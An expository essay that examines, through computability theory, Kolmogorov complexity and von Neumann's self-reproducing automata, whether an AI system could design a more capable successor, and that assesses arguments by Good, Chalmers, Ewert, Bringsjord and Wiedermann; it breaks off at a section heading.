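# Can an AI system design a more capable successor? Arguments from computability and from evolutionary search

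## The question and the ideas from computability it rests on

An AI system is a computer program, usually a trained neural network together with the ordinary code that runs it, and computer programs can write other programs. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each system helps to build a more capable one, which does the same in turn. A successor is any program or AI system that another system produces to replace or outdo itself. Whether a system can design a successor more capable than itself is partly an engineering question and partly a question about what programs can do at all. Mathematicians had results on the second question in the 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer.

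The best-known argument that such a process would work comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

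The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), spelled out a step that Good left out of his short passage. Suppose people build a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, it is no better than the best they can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows. The argument depends on the premise that a more intelligent system is also a better designer, and better by enough. If the gains were 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, halving each time, their total would never exceed 20, however many generations followed. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised an objection of this kind, and Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he had stipulated a minimum gain for every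 generation. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether real systems would achieve the minimum.

Other writers hold that the theory of computation rules out the first step. Winston Ewert (2024), in *Programmer*, uses a theorem about programs that never stop (the halting problem) to argue that an AI system cannot build even a slightly more intelligent one.

### What "more capable" can mean

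Chalmers grants that his argument assumes a measure that assigns every system an intelligence value. For most purposes, we can assume less and define capability as how well a system performs on a stated range of tasks with stated resources, such as an hour of computing on a given machine. This definition still allows at least three different comparisons, and whether an AI system can design a more capable successor depends on which one is used.

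In the simplest sense, a successor is more capable if it solves more tasks. If a program solves 60 of a fixed set of 100 problems and its successor solves 75, the successor is more capable on that set. It may still fail some problems that the old program solved, so the order can reverse on a different set or if the problems are weighted differently. The theory of computation gives no general reason why a program that solves 60 of the problems could not write one that solves 75.

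A successor may also do the same tasks faster. Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence and describes a "speed explosion" that could happen without any gain in intelligence. Suppose machine designers double the speed of computers every two years and themselves run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years, though physical limits would stop it well before then. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an essay on the mathematics of self-improvement, makes a related point about recent economic models of AI research. Because intelligence is so hard to measure, some of these models track how efficiently AI systems use computing power. The amount of AI labour grows without limit in such a model, and Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion".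 In practice, speed can affect which tasks a system can do, because a faster copy of a program may well solve more problems in an hour than the original, even though it would solve nothing new if both had unlimited time.

The remaining way to compare systems is by the class of functions they can compute, however long it takes. Chalmers reports that the logician Selmer Bringsjord uses this comparison to argue that systems at the level of ordinary computers can never create systems above that level, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replies that intelligence in the usual sense is not a matter of computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and nobody has shown that people are near the top of it. The reply seems right, and looking more closely at what a program is helps explain why.

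### Programs and the machine that runs them all

A computer stores a program as a finite string of zeros and ones, which can be read as a whole number. The same is true of a neural network, because its trained weights are a finite list of numbers. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an AI agent, including its weights and code, as a single number *p*. Given an input, program *p* either produces an output and stops after a finite number of steps, or runs forever.

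A universal machine is a program that can run any other program. It takes the text of a program and an input, and carries out that program's steps on the input. Any laptop with a programming language installed is a universal machine, apart from its finite memory. A universal machine can therefore compute any function that another program can compute.

So if "more capable" means computing a larger class of functions, no program is more capable than a universal machine. This applies to a laptop and to any AI system that can write and run arbitrary code, but it doesn't limit how many tasks a successor can solve in an hour. A program that isn't universal can easily produce a more capable one. For example, a program that only prints a stored text has one fixed output, but if that text is an interpreter for some programming language, the printed program is universal.

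### The halting problem

Some programs plainly stop and some plainly do not. Others are hard to call, and a few lines of code are enough to write one:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two prime numbers:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

This program looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It checks each even number in turn, starting with 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. Each check takes finite time, because only finitely many primes are smaller than the number being checked. The program halts if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true. Mathematicians have neither proved the conjecture nor found an exception, so nobody knows whether the program halts.

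The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. No program can do this in every case. Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, collect several such attributions and ask whether they are correct.

Suppose that somebody has written a program H which takes the text of any program *p* and any input *x*, always stops, and always prints the truth: "halts" if *p* halts on *x*, and "runs for ever" if it does not. Build a new program D around H. D takes one program text *p* as its input and does the following:

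1. It runs H on the pair (*p*, *p*), to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H prints "halts", D enters an endless loop.
3. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops at once.

A program can take its own text as input; a word-counting program, for example, can count the words in its own source code. D is also a program, so it has a text, *d*. Suppose we run D on *d*. If H prints "halts" for the pair (*d*, *d*), D enters its loop and never halts, so H was wrong. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops, and H was wrong again. By assumption H always prints one of these two answers, so no such H exists.

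Mathematicians call this a diagonal construction. It can be shown with a table that has a row for every program and a column for every program text used as input, where each cell records whether that program halts on that text. D does the opposite of the first program in the first column, the opposite of the second program in the second column, and so on down the diagonal, so its behaviour matches no row. Since every program has a row, D cannot be a program, and neither can the H from which D was made.

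The theorem rules out a single program that correctly determines, for every program, whether it halts. It does not identify any particular program whose halting nobody could ever determine. For the Goldbach search, one program that prints "halts" and another that prints "runs for ever" already exist, and one of them is right. The theorem also does not rule out a partial halting detector, which gives correct verdicts for some programs and none for the rest. A crude one is easy to write. It reports "halts" for any program without loops or other repetition, and otherwise gives no verdict. Better ones recognise many kinds of loop.

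### Waiting for an answer

Computer scientists call a question decidable if some program answers it correctly in finite time for every input. "Is this number prime?" is decidable. So is "Does this program halt within a million steps?", since one can run the program for a million steps to find out. Without the step limit, the question is undecidable. If a program halts, running it will eventually show this, but no algorithm can reliably confirm that a program runs forever.

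A question is semi-decidable if some procedure confirms every "yes" in finite time, though it may run for ever when the answer is "no". Whether a program halts is semi-decidable, because one can run the program and wait for it to stop. Whether a program runs for ever is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could alternate between steps of the program and steps of a procedure that confirms every case of running for ever. Eventually either the program would halt or the procedure would confirm that it never will. That would decide the halting problem, which no program can do.

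So the Goldbach search will eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but waiting can never show that none exists, because a program still running after a trillion steps might stop at the next one. A mathematician might prove the conjecture, which would show that this program never stops, but no mechanical method supplies such a proof for every program that runs forever.

### Rice's theorem

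Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the undecidability of halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property. Examples include "outputs 1 on input 0", "sorts every list correctly" and "never prints a false equation".

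The proof turns a decider for any of these properties into a decider for halting. Suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead, since deciding one decides the other.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program *g* has it. Now let *p* be any program and *x* any input, and let *q* be a program that, on input *y*, runs *p* on *x*, discards the result, and then runs *g* on *y*.

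If *p* halts on *x*, *q* finishes its first stage and then computes what *g* computes, so it has the property. If *p* never halts on *x*, *q* never finishes its first stage, so it behaves like the looping program and lacks the property. A program that could decide whether *q* has the property could therefore decide whether *p* halts on *x*, for any *p* and *x*.

Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. It doesn't cover the program's length, instructions or running time. "Computes the same answers faster" is therefore outside its scope, and an impossibility result about speed needs a separate argument. "Computes better answers, on every input and with no time limit" is within its scope, and Moser and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to derive that no general test for improvement exists.

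### Producing, recognising and guaranteeing

People who ask whether a machine can build a better one may be asking whether it can produce a better successor, recognise that a given candidate is better, or guarantee that an automatic test that always stops will recognise every better candidate. The third task is the most demanding. A test that accepts everything would provide the guarantee but be worthless, so the guarantee is only interesting if the test also rejects candidates that are no better.

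Producing a successor is trivial on its own. A program of a few lines can print every string of zeros and ones, shortest first and in numerical order within each length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on). Every program is such a string, so every program appears in the list after finitely many steps, including every AI system that anyone will ever write, with all its weights. If a more capable successor to some system exists as a program, the list will include it. Theorems about halting don't rule this out, because the printing program doesn't have to determine anything about the strings it prints.

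The program also doesn't identify which of the strings it prints is the successor. There are $2^{n+1}-2$ strings of at most $n$ bits, so to cover every program of up to 1,000 bits, about two lines of printed text, it must print a number of strings that has 302 digits. Nobody proposes to build AI this way, but the example refutes any argument that a simple program cannot output a more capable one. The difficulty is in picking out the right string and reaching it with a feasible amount of computation.

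Some of the picking can be automated. Suppose the task is to find the prime factors of one particular large number. A procedure can run one step of the first listed program, then one step each of the first two, then of the first three, and so on, so that a program stuck in an endless loop doesn't hold up the others. Whenever a program prints an answer, the procedure checks that the factors are prime and multiply to the original number. It will find a program that succeeds, because such a program prints its answer in finite time and the answer is simple to check. If instead the successor must never give a wrong answer to any of infinitely many questions, a thousand right answers are encouraging but don't prove that the next one will be right.

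In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) consider both producing and recognising improvements for a program that can read and rewrite its own description. The program can rewrite itself into any source code, but no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. These results are compatible because producing a better program and recognising it are different tasks. Good's chain of machines requires only one better successor to be produced and recognised in each generation, even if any number of others are passed over.

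## Arguments that a machine cannot build a cleverer machine

Winston Ewert, Selmer Bringsjord and Jiří Wiedermann use the theory of computation to argue against Good's chain of machines. Ewert argues that a program can build only programs weaker than itself, so the chain never starts. Bringsjord and Wiedermann equate superintelligence with the ability to solve problems that no ordinary computer can solve, so even if the chain starts, it never reaches superintelligence.

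### Ewert's argument from halting detectors

Ewert is a programmer and a supporter of intelligent design, the view that life shows signs of a designer. His argument appeared in a chapter of *Minding the Brain* (2023), and he explained it at more length in a podcast interview, which ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026) carries in full. He leaves consciousness aside, since he doesn't think computation can explain it, and deals only with problem-solving, meaning any mental work that ends in the answer to a question. His case has five steps:

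1. Every question that takes reasoning to answer is equivalent to a question about whether some program halts.
2. A person or an AI system, considered as a solver of problems, is therefore a partial halting detector.
3. Building an AI system means building a partial halting detector, and the builder has to establish that its verdicts are correct.
4. A detector can establish this only for detectors less powerful than itself.
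5. So a computational builder, human or machine, can build only something less intelligent than itself.

Ewert uses Goldbach's conjecture and a more general example from logic to turn questions into programs. Suppose somebody asks whether a conclusion follows from certain premises. A program can try every possible proof in turn and stop if one leads from the premises to the conclusion. The program halts exactly if the conclusion has a proof, so he calls the halting problem the "uber task".

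Ewert thinks the places where people get stuck show that they are only partial detectors. His example, in Mind Matters' *Dr. Winston Ewert* (a transcript of the first half of the interview), is the busy beaver numbers, which record the largest number that a program of a given length can describe. People have worked these out for some very short programs, but as the length grows, there are soon too many programs to check. Ewert would expect a computer that had reached the limits of its algorithm to get stuck in the same way.

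The argument depends mainly on the claim that a halting detector can confirm only weaker detectors. A detector is incorrect if it gives a false verdict on any program, so one can write a program that searches its verdicts for a mistake and runs forever if there is none. Ewert infers that whether a detector is correct is itself a halting question, which another detector might answer. He then uses the diagonal construction, which shows that every detector gives a wrong verdict or none on a program built to contradict it. He concludes that no detector can confirm that it, or any more powerful detector, is correct.

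Ewert says in the interview that one can always extend a detector by adding another pattern of halting or non-halting programs. But the extended detector is reliable only if its builder can tell that the new pattern is right, and a builder who can tell is, in Ewert's words, "already that intelligent".

From this Ewert concludes that AI systems will come closer to human ability without matching it, and that no AI system will start a chain of ever cleverer ones. He also concludes that natural selection, a computationally simple process, can't have produced the human mind, so something with greater powers of halting detection must have. He argues that an infinite series of ever stronger algorithms would explain nothing, so the series must end in an intelligence that is not an algorithm, which he takes to point towards God. The physicist Roger Penrose used a similar argument to conclude that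 the human mind is not computational, whereas Ewert holds that the mind is computational but has a non-computational source. He regards his conclusion as new, according to Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*.

### Building a stronger detector

Turning every task into a halting question removes its time limit. A student in an exam has three hours to find an answer, and whether a given program would find it within three hours on a given computer is decidable. An AI system could therefore build a successor that gets better exam marks but is no better at judging which programs run forever.

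Some questions are also hard to restate as whether a program halts. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. A counterexample would be a point after which no more pairs appear, but confirming that would take an endless search, so the obvious program for finding a counterexample would never halt. Ewert's cognitive tasks also include judgements of likelihood, such as whether the sun will probably rise tomorrow, and it is unclear which program's halting would settle that.

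Even for halting questions, the diagonal construction shows less than Ewert's argument needs. He says in the interview that a detector could in principle judge every program except itself, but no such detector exists. If a correct detector left only finitely many programs undecided, a programmer could add the missing verdicts by hand, and the result would solve the halting problem. Every correct detector therefore leaves infinitely many programs undecided, and a stronger one is always possible.

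Building a stronger halting detector can be very easy. Suppose a detector runs any program for 1,000 steps, reports "halts" if the program stops in that time, and otherwise gives no verdict. It is never wrong, because it reports only on programs that have already stopped. Changing 1,000 to 2,000 in its code produces a detector that gives all the old verdicts and adds correct ones for programs that stop after 1,001 to 2,000 steps, which are easy to write. For every number *T*, a detector with a limit of 2*T* steps is strictly stronger than one with a limit of *T*. A program can make this improvement just by finding the limit in the detector's code and doubling it. After 40 rounds the limit is about a million billion steps, but the doubling program has not changed and still can't detect whether any program halts.

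One might object that the new detector merely waits longer. It also never identifies a program that runs forever, which is what a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would do. But there is a construction for those programs as well. Let *D* be any program that prints a list, possibly an endless one, of programs that never halt, and suppose that the list contains no mistakes. *D* may draw on everything that mathematicians know about endless loops. Build a program *q* that does the following:

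1. It runs *D* and checks each new entry on the list.
2. If the entry is *q*'s own text, *q* stops. Otherwise it goes on to the next entry.

A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text in this way. If *D* listed *q*, then *q* would stop, so *D* would have listed a program that halts, contradicting the assumption that its list has no mistakes. So *D* never lists *q*, and *q* is a non-halting program that *D* misses. A detector that prints *q* and then everything on *D*'s list is correct and strictly stronger than *D*.

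A short program can write *q* from the text of *D*, then do the same for each improved detector, without end. The program doesn't have to answer any halting questions itself. Nobody has to check the new detector for mistakes either, because the reasoning above shows that if *D* is correct, *D* with *q* added is also correct.

This also answers Ewert's question about how a builder could know that an addition is right. The builder knows it from a general argument about the method, which is a few lines long and covers even detectors whose individual verdicts no person could check. Programmers often rely on such arguments, for example when they verify that a multiplication routine is correct without being able to multiply thousand-digit numbers in their heads.

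However, the gains from these constructions are small. Adding *q* settles the behaviour of one artificial program of no independent interest, and doubling the time limit can double the detector's running time. Neither improvement is close to the difference between a weak mathematician and a strong one. The correctness of *D* is also an assumption. If *D* lists even one program that halts, its successor inherits the error, and the construction provides no way to detect it.

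A claim close to Ewert's premise is true. If a builder accepts a detector only after proving it correct, the builder can adopt all the detector's verdicts and also conclude that the corresponding *q* never halts. Given unlimited time, such a builder can therefore settle every question the detector can, and at least one more. Under a time limit, however, the detector may settle in a second what would take its builder a century. The claim also does not cover a builder that tries out changes without proofs and keeps those that seem to work.

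Real AI systems fall outside Ewert's argument for a simpler reason. The argument requires detectors to be accurate, and real systems make mistakes. A system that answers 80% of questions correctly and the rest incorrectly is not an accurate detector. A successor that answers 90% correctly is not one either, but it is still an improvement.

Ewert's conclusion about the human mind fails because it depends on the same false premise, that detectors come only from stronger detectors. He came to the subject after studying computer simulations of evolution, and he says the programmers had steered them towards the results they wanted. He may be right about those programs. But the halting problem gives no separate reason to think a simple process can't produce a sophisticated algorithm, and on the standard scientific account, human evolution produced one.

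His forecast for AI is hard to test unless it fails. He acknowledges in ID the Future that a singularity would refute him. He counts the progress of ChatGPT and similar systems in his favour, because he expected AI to approach human ability. People who believe in Good's chain expected that too, so this progress doesn't support his forecast over theirs.

### Bringsjord's argument from computational classes

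Bringsjord compares ordinary computers with stronger, hypothetical machines. Any ordinary computer, however fast, is a Turing-level machine, meaning it computes only what programs can compute. A super-Turing machine, or hypercomputer, would compute something no program can, such as the answer to every halting question. One imagined design, the Zeno machine, takes half a minute for its first step, a quarter for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in a minute. It could finish the Goldbach search even if the conjecture is true.

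Nobody has built a hypercomputer. Some physical theories, taken in isolation, allow infinite computation in finite time, but Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that modern physics raises severe barriers to it. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), who consider superintelligence together with hypercomputation, also see no clear path to superintelligence through quantum technology.

In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, Bringsjord complains that the usual view of intelligence as information processing is too coarse, because it doesn't specify how powerful the processing has to be. His main argument against the singularity, as Chalmers reports it, is that no chain of Turing-level machines can produce a super-Turing one, and so none can reach superintelligence. Chalmers uses that word for intelligence as far beyond the cleverest people as people are beyond a mouse. Bringsjord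 also argues that people are themselves super-Turing, so ordinary AI can't even reach the human level.

The claim about creation is correct if "create" means "print as a program". If an ordinary program could print a program that solved the halting problem, anybody could run the printed program on a laptop, and the halting problem would be solvable. But Bringsjord's argument also requires superintelligence to be super-Turing. Chalmers sees no reason to accept this, since intelligence varies widely within one computational class. A program that picks chess moves at random and one that beats the world champion are both Turing-level. This objection is enough to defeat the main argument, and it doesn't require rejecting the theorem, only the assumption that the theorem is about intelligence.

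Chalmers also suggests that a Turing-level machine might be able to create a super-Turing one, if physics allows such machines. The theorem covers only what a machine can make from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. An AI system might instead observe and manipulate physical processes. For example, it could send a laboratory computable instructions for building a device around a physical process that no program can reproduce.

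The further argument, about the human level, depends on people being super-Turing. Chalmers finds little reason to believe this. Elsewhere Bringsjord has defended it with arguments based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Chalmers thinks fail. One might argue from the detector *D* that no program can capture everything that people can see, because people can see that *q* never halts although *D* doesn't list it, and the same is true for any other correct list. But people know that *q* never halts only if they know that *D* is correct, and a program given the same assumption can draw the same conclusion. If *D* were a complete description of some mathematician's reasoning, nobody, including the mathematician, would be in a position to say that it never makes a mistake.

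If people are super-Turing, some non-computational process in nature must underlie their intelligence, since people are presumably natural systems. Chalmers sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use that process in an artificial system. Bringsjord rules this out with the premise that the resources for creating AI are limited to the Turing level. Chalmers replies that Bringsjord gives no argument for the premise, and that there is little reason to believe it if people themselves exceed that level.

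If nothing in nature can compute more than a Turing machine can, then people can't either, and machines may surpass them while staying within that limit. Hutter's working assumption is that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature, including the human mind and body. If something in nature can compute more, people may have access to it, but so may AI systems.

### Wiedermann's argument from the arithmetical hierarchy

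Wiedermann (2012) argues in *A computability argument against superintelligence* that the Sigma-2 class of problems in the arithmetical hierarchy is an upper bound on human-level intelligence. He also argues that even exponential growth in computing power won't take a machine beyond that level.

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions about whole numbers by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". "Program *p* halts" means that there is a number *t* such that *p* stops within *t* steps. For any particular *t*, one can check this in finite time. Logicians call questions of this form Sigma-1. A Sigma-2 question has the form "Is there a number *n* such that, for every number *m*, a checkable condition holds?" One example is whether there are only finitely many twin primes, which means that there is a number *n* such that, for every *m* larger than *n*, *m* and *m* + 2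 are not both prime.

Sigma-1 questions are semi-decidable, so if the answer is "yes", a long enough search will confirm it. For a Sigma-2 question, such as whether there are only finitely many twin primes, a search may not be enough. Confirming by search that there are none above a certain *n* would require checking infinitely many numbers. A device that solved the halting problem would help, because for each *n* one could use it to check whether a program that searches for twin primes above *n* ever halts. Trying *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on would then find a suitable *n* if there is one. If there is none, the search would never end, even with the device.

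Wiedermann points out that Sigma-2 contains problems whose complexity grows faster than any computable function, which is why he thinks faster hardware can't help. The halting problem, which also belongs to the class, illustrates how such growth arises. Let *B*(*n*) be the longest running time among *n*-bit programs that take no input and eventually halt. If a program could compute, for every *n*, a number at least as large as *B*(*n*), one could decide whether any *n*-bit program halts by running it for that many steps, since a program still running after *B*(*n*) steps will never halt. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no computable function keeps up with *B*(*n*). Computers that double in speed every year are $2^n$ times as fast after *n* years, and because $2^n$ is computable, this speedup can't keep up with *B*(*n*) either.

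Wiedermann represents a mind or an AI system as an evolving interactive system. An interactive system keeps running while new inputs arrive, whereas a textbook machine receives its whole input at the start, computes, and stops. An evolving system's construction can also change over time, as when owners replace a computer's processor and software. The system is non-uniform, meaning that no single program has to determine all these changes.

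Such systems can do more than ordinary computers because the changes can bring in new information. Suppose that a system has to decide which of the 1,024 ten-bit programs halt, and an update supplies the fact that exactly 600 do. The system can run all 1,024 in parallel until 600 have halted, and the other 424 must then run forever. A number of at most eleven bits is therefore enough to decide every case. Such a number exists for every other program length too, but no program can compute all of these numbers, so they have to come from outside the system. Theorists call this kind of information advice.

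In this model, Wiedermann finds an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems, including some at the human level and some above it. He counts all those above it as superintelligent. So he claims only that growth in computing power can't produce a cleverer system, not that such a system is impossible.

This follows only if outperforming people means solving a larger class of problems, and if people are at the upper bound. An upper bound on human ability may lie far above what people can do. No human runner can exceed 100 kilometres an hour, but a robot doesn't have to reach that speed to win a race. People can't solve Sigma-2 problems in general, since nobody knows whether there are infinitely many twin primes. A machine could outperform people on every problem anyone has ever solved while staying well within Sigma-2.

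An AI system can also improve without more computing power, by using a better algorithm on the same hardware. If people gain some non-computable advantage from outside information, an AI system with access to the same surroundings might gain it too.

### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Even if people and all their machines belong to one computational class, there may be a greatest possible intelligence within it. Hutter asks whether intelligence has an upper bound and whether such a bound would prevent an "intelligence singularity", which he defines as infinite intelligence in finite time. He distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. An upper bound would rule out a singularity, but it would rule out an explosion only if it were fairly close to the human level.

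Hutter similarly expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he thinks present computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into "computronium", the best possible computer per unit of matter, could still come reasonably close to one. He adds that engineering difficulties could stop the process well before that.

Hutter's earlier work *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers a more exact version of the question, which is whether, among all agents that compute for at most a time *t* before each action, one is at least as intelligent as every other. Hutter says that there may be no such agent. In that case, every agent within the time limit is less intelligent than some other agent within the same limit. He suggests that one can realistically hope only for an agent that matches all of them but takes *c* times as long,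 for some constant *c*, which may be so large that the agent is useless in practice. Even so, this falls far short of showing that a system can build only weaker systems.

If there is a ceiling, it may be hard to notice from far below. In Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a footnote gives a simple equation for growth that levels off. Let *A* be the capability of an AI system. Exponential growth follows $dA/dt = kA$, where *k* is a constant. Subtracting a small term gives

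$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K},$$

and *A* now levels off at the height *K*. If *K* is 1,000, the extra term slows growth by only 0.1% when *A* is 1 and by 1% when *A* is 10. It halves the growth rate when *A* is 500. Measurements from the early part of the curve would look almost exactly exponential, so they would say little about where the ceiling is or whether there is one. Ord allows for both conceptual and practical limits, but notes that a model of explosive growth could still hold over a very large range of capabilities if the limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

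Growth without a ceiling need not lead to a singularity either. Ord's example is the equation $dA/dt = A \log A$. If *A* starts at 10, it squares itself at equal intervals, reaching 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. It eventually outpaces every exponential curve, but it is finite at every date.

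## Whether a program can produce something more complex than itself

In five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann discussed why complexity seems to fall whenever one machine builds another, as when a factory produces tools simpler than itself. Living things reproduce without this loss, and some of their descendants have become far more complex. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for a threshold of complexity beyond which machines could do the same.

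Von Neumann concluded that whether an automaton can build something as complex as itself depends on how many parts it has. In a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, he says that below a certain number of parts "complication is degenerative", so each automaton builds only simpler ones. Above that number, automata can build others at least as complex as themselves, and the process can become "explosive". He never defined complication exactly, but he described it as "the potentiality to do things" and said he meant how involved an object's purposive operations are, not how involved the object is.

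### A machine that uses its description twice

Von Neumann imagined an automaton floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it can pick up and join together. To reproduce, it needs a description of itself. If the description had to cover the whole machine, including the description, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. His design avoids this by using a tape and three components:

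- The constructor, A, reads a tape and builds whatever machine the tape describes.
- The copier, B, duplicates a tape without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, operates A and B in the right order.

The tape describes A, B and C. C first makes B copy the tape. A then follows one copy to build a new A, B and C, and C attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it. The tape doesn't have to describe itself because the automaton uses it both as instructions and as text to copy. Programs that print their own source code use the same method, storing a template of themselves as data and using it both as instructions for producing the output and as part of the output.

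According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, von Neumann wanted machines that could do useful work as well as reproduce. Such a machine can carry a further device, D, which is also described on the tape so that every descendant has one. A random change to the description of A, B or C may leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but if the change is to the description of D, the offspring can still reproduce and will pass it on. Some of these changes may make D more elaborate, so complexity can grow over the generations.

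In this account, however, the additions come from outside the machine. The constructor can also build something far more complicated than itself in a single step, but only if somebody supplies a tape describing it. Whether a machine can add complexity without outside help depends on how complexity is measured.

### The limit for a closed program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it as

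$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where *U* is a universal machine and $|p|$ is the length of the program *p*. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Changing the programming language changes these values by at most a constant.

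Now consider a closed chain of programs, meaning one that receives no data and no random bits from outside. Program $p_0$ prints $p_1$, which prints $p_2$, and so on. To reproduce $p_n$, one needs only the text of $p_0$, the number *n*, and a short routine that runs a program, then runs its output, and stops after *n* rounds. Therefore

$$K(p_n) \le |p_0| + K(n) + c,$$

where *c* is the length of the routine and is the same for every chain. Writing down *n* takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the complexity of the programs can rise only about that far above the length of the first one.

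For example, let *n* be one billion, which has 30 binary digits. The routine has to know where the number ends, so a self-delimiting code gives its length first. Four zeros show that the length has five binary digits, the digits 11110 give the length as 30, and the 30 digits of the number follow, for a total of 39 bits. If $p_0$ is a million bits long, a billion generations can therefore add only about 40 bits plus the constant.

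A closed chain needs roughly $2^b$ generations to gain *b* bits of complexity, so a gain of 100 bits takes about $10^{30}$ generations. This is also why the program that prints every possible string takes so long to reach a complex one.

People sometimes state the limit too strongly. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a mailing-list post about recursive self-improvement, lists among the arguments against it that a Turing machine "cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". Peter de Blanc replied with a counterexample in which a machine prints a copy of itself with a model number one higher, and each copy does the same. The series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. Some machine in the series must therefore be more complex than the first, and the earliest such machine was printed by one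 less complex than itself. McCabe (2008), in a reply under the same title, accepts the counterexample but thinks it misses the point, because a theorem still limits an output's complexity to that of the function and its input, plus a small constant.

### Mahoney's model of self-improvement

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a formal model of recursive self-improvement that Mahoney published in 2010. In the model, a goal is a function *G* that gives every number a score. A program receives a time limit *t* and outputs a number, or 0 if it has not finished after *t* steps. The program has the goal *G* if a longer time limit never lowers its score and, for any limit, some longer one raises it. A successor counts as an improvement only if, among other conditions, it scores higher than its predecessor at some time limit.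 Given the input −1, each program prints its successor, and the resulting chain counts as recursive self-improvement if it continues forever and each program improves on the last.

Mahoney proves that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than $\log n$, as the general limit suggests. Yampolskiy concludes that only "a very limited amount of knowledge gain" would be possible in practice.

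But slow growth in complexity doesn't imply slow growth in the score. Suppose the goal is to print large numbers, and the *n*th program prints $2^n t$. Each successor doubles the score if the time limit is long enough for it to finish. After 30 generations the score is more than a billion times as high, but describing the new program takes only the shared code and the number 30. The logarithmic limit therefore applies to the length of the description and not to performance, although nobody would call printing larger numbers this way a gain in intelligence.

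Mahoney had doubts about his definitions while drafting the paper. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes messages in which he calls his own self-improving program "rather trivial" and concedes that, under the draft's definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from a simple program that does better with more time. He wanted self-improvement to cover only processes that use no outside information, so he excluded evolution, machine learning and human education. The model therefore has little bearing on systems that learn from their surroundings.

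### Chaitin's limit on proofs

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a related limit on what a set of axioms can prove. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to print all the theorems. Let *n* be the length of that program in bits. If the system proves nothing false, it can settle whether each program up to a given length halts only if that length is at most about *n* bits.

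The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that the system settles the halting of every program of up to *m* bits that takes no input. A search program can then do the following:

1. It prints theorems until it has a verdict on each of these programs.
2. It runs all those that halt and collects their outputs.
3. It prints the first string that is not among the outputs.

No program of up to *m* bits prints that string, so its complexity is greater than *m*. But the search program prints it using only the *n* bits of the formal system, the number *m*, and a fixed routine of some length *c*. Hence $m < n + K(m) + c$, so *m* can exceed *n* only by a logarithmic amount plus a constant.

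The limit applies to settling the halting question for every program of a given length. A small formal system can still settle it for many programs far longer than itself, such as million-bit programs without loops. Repeatedly building a stronger halting detector doesn't escape the limit, because the first detector and the number of rounds are enough to describe the latest one.

A formal system can get well past its limit only by adding axioms that contain new information. Coin flips supply new bits, but the chance of guessing *k* missing bits correctly is only one in $2^k$. Still, a successor could be a much better mathematician than its designer without approaching the limit. Nobody yet knows, for example, whether a program of a few lines that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will ever halt.

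### Why complexity is not capability

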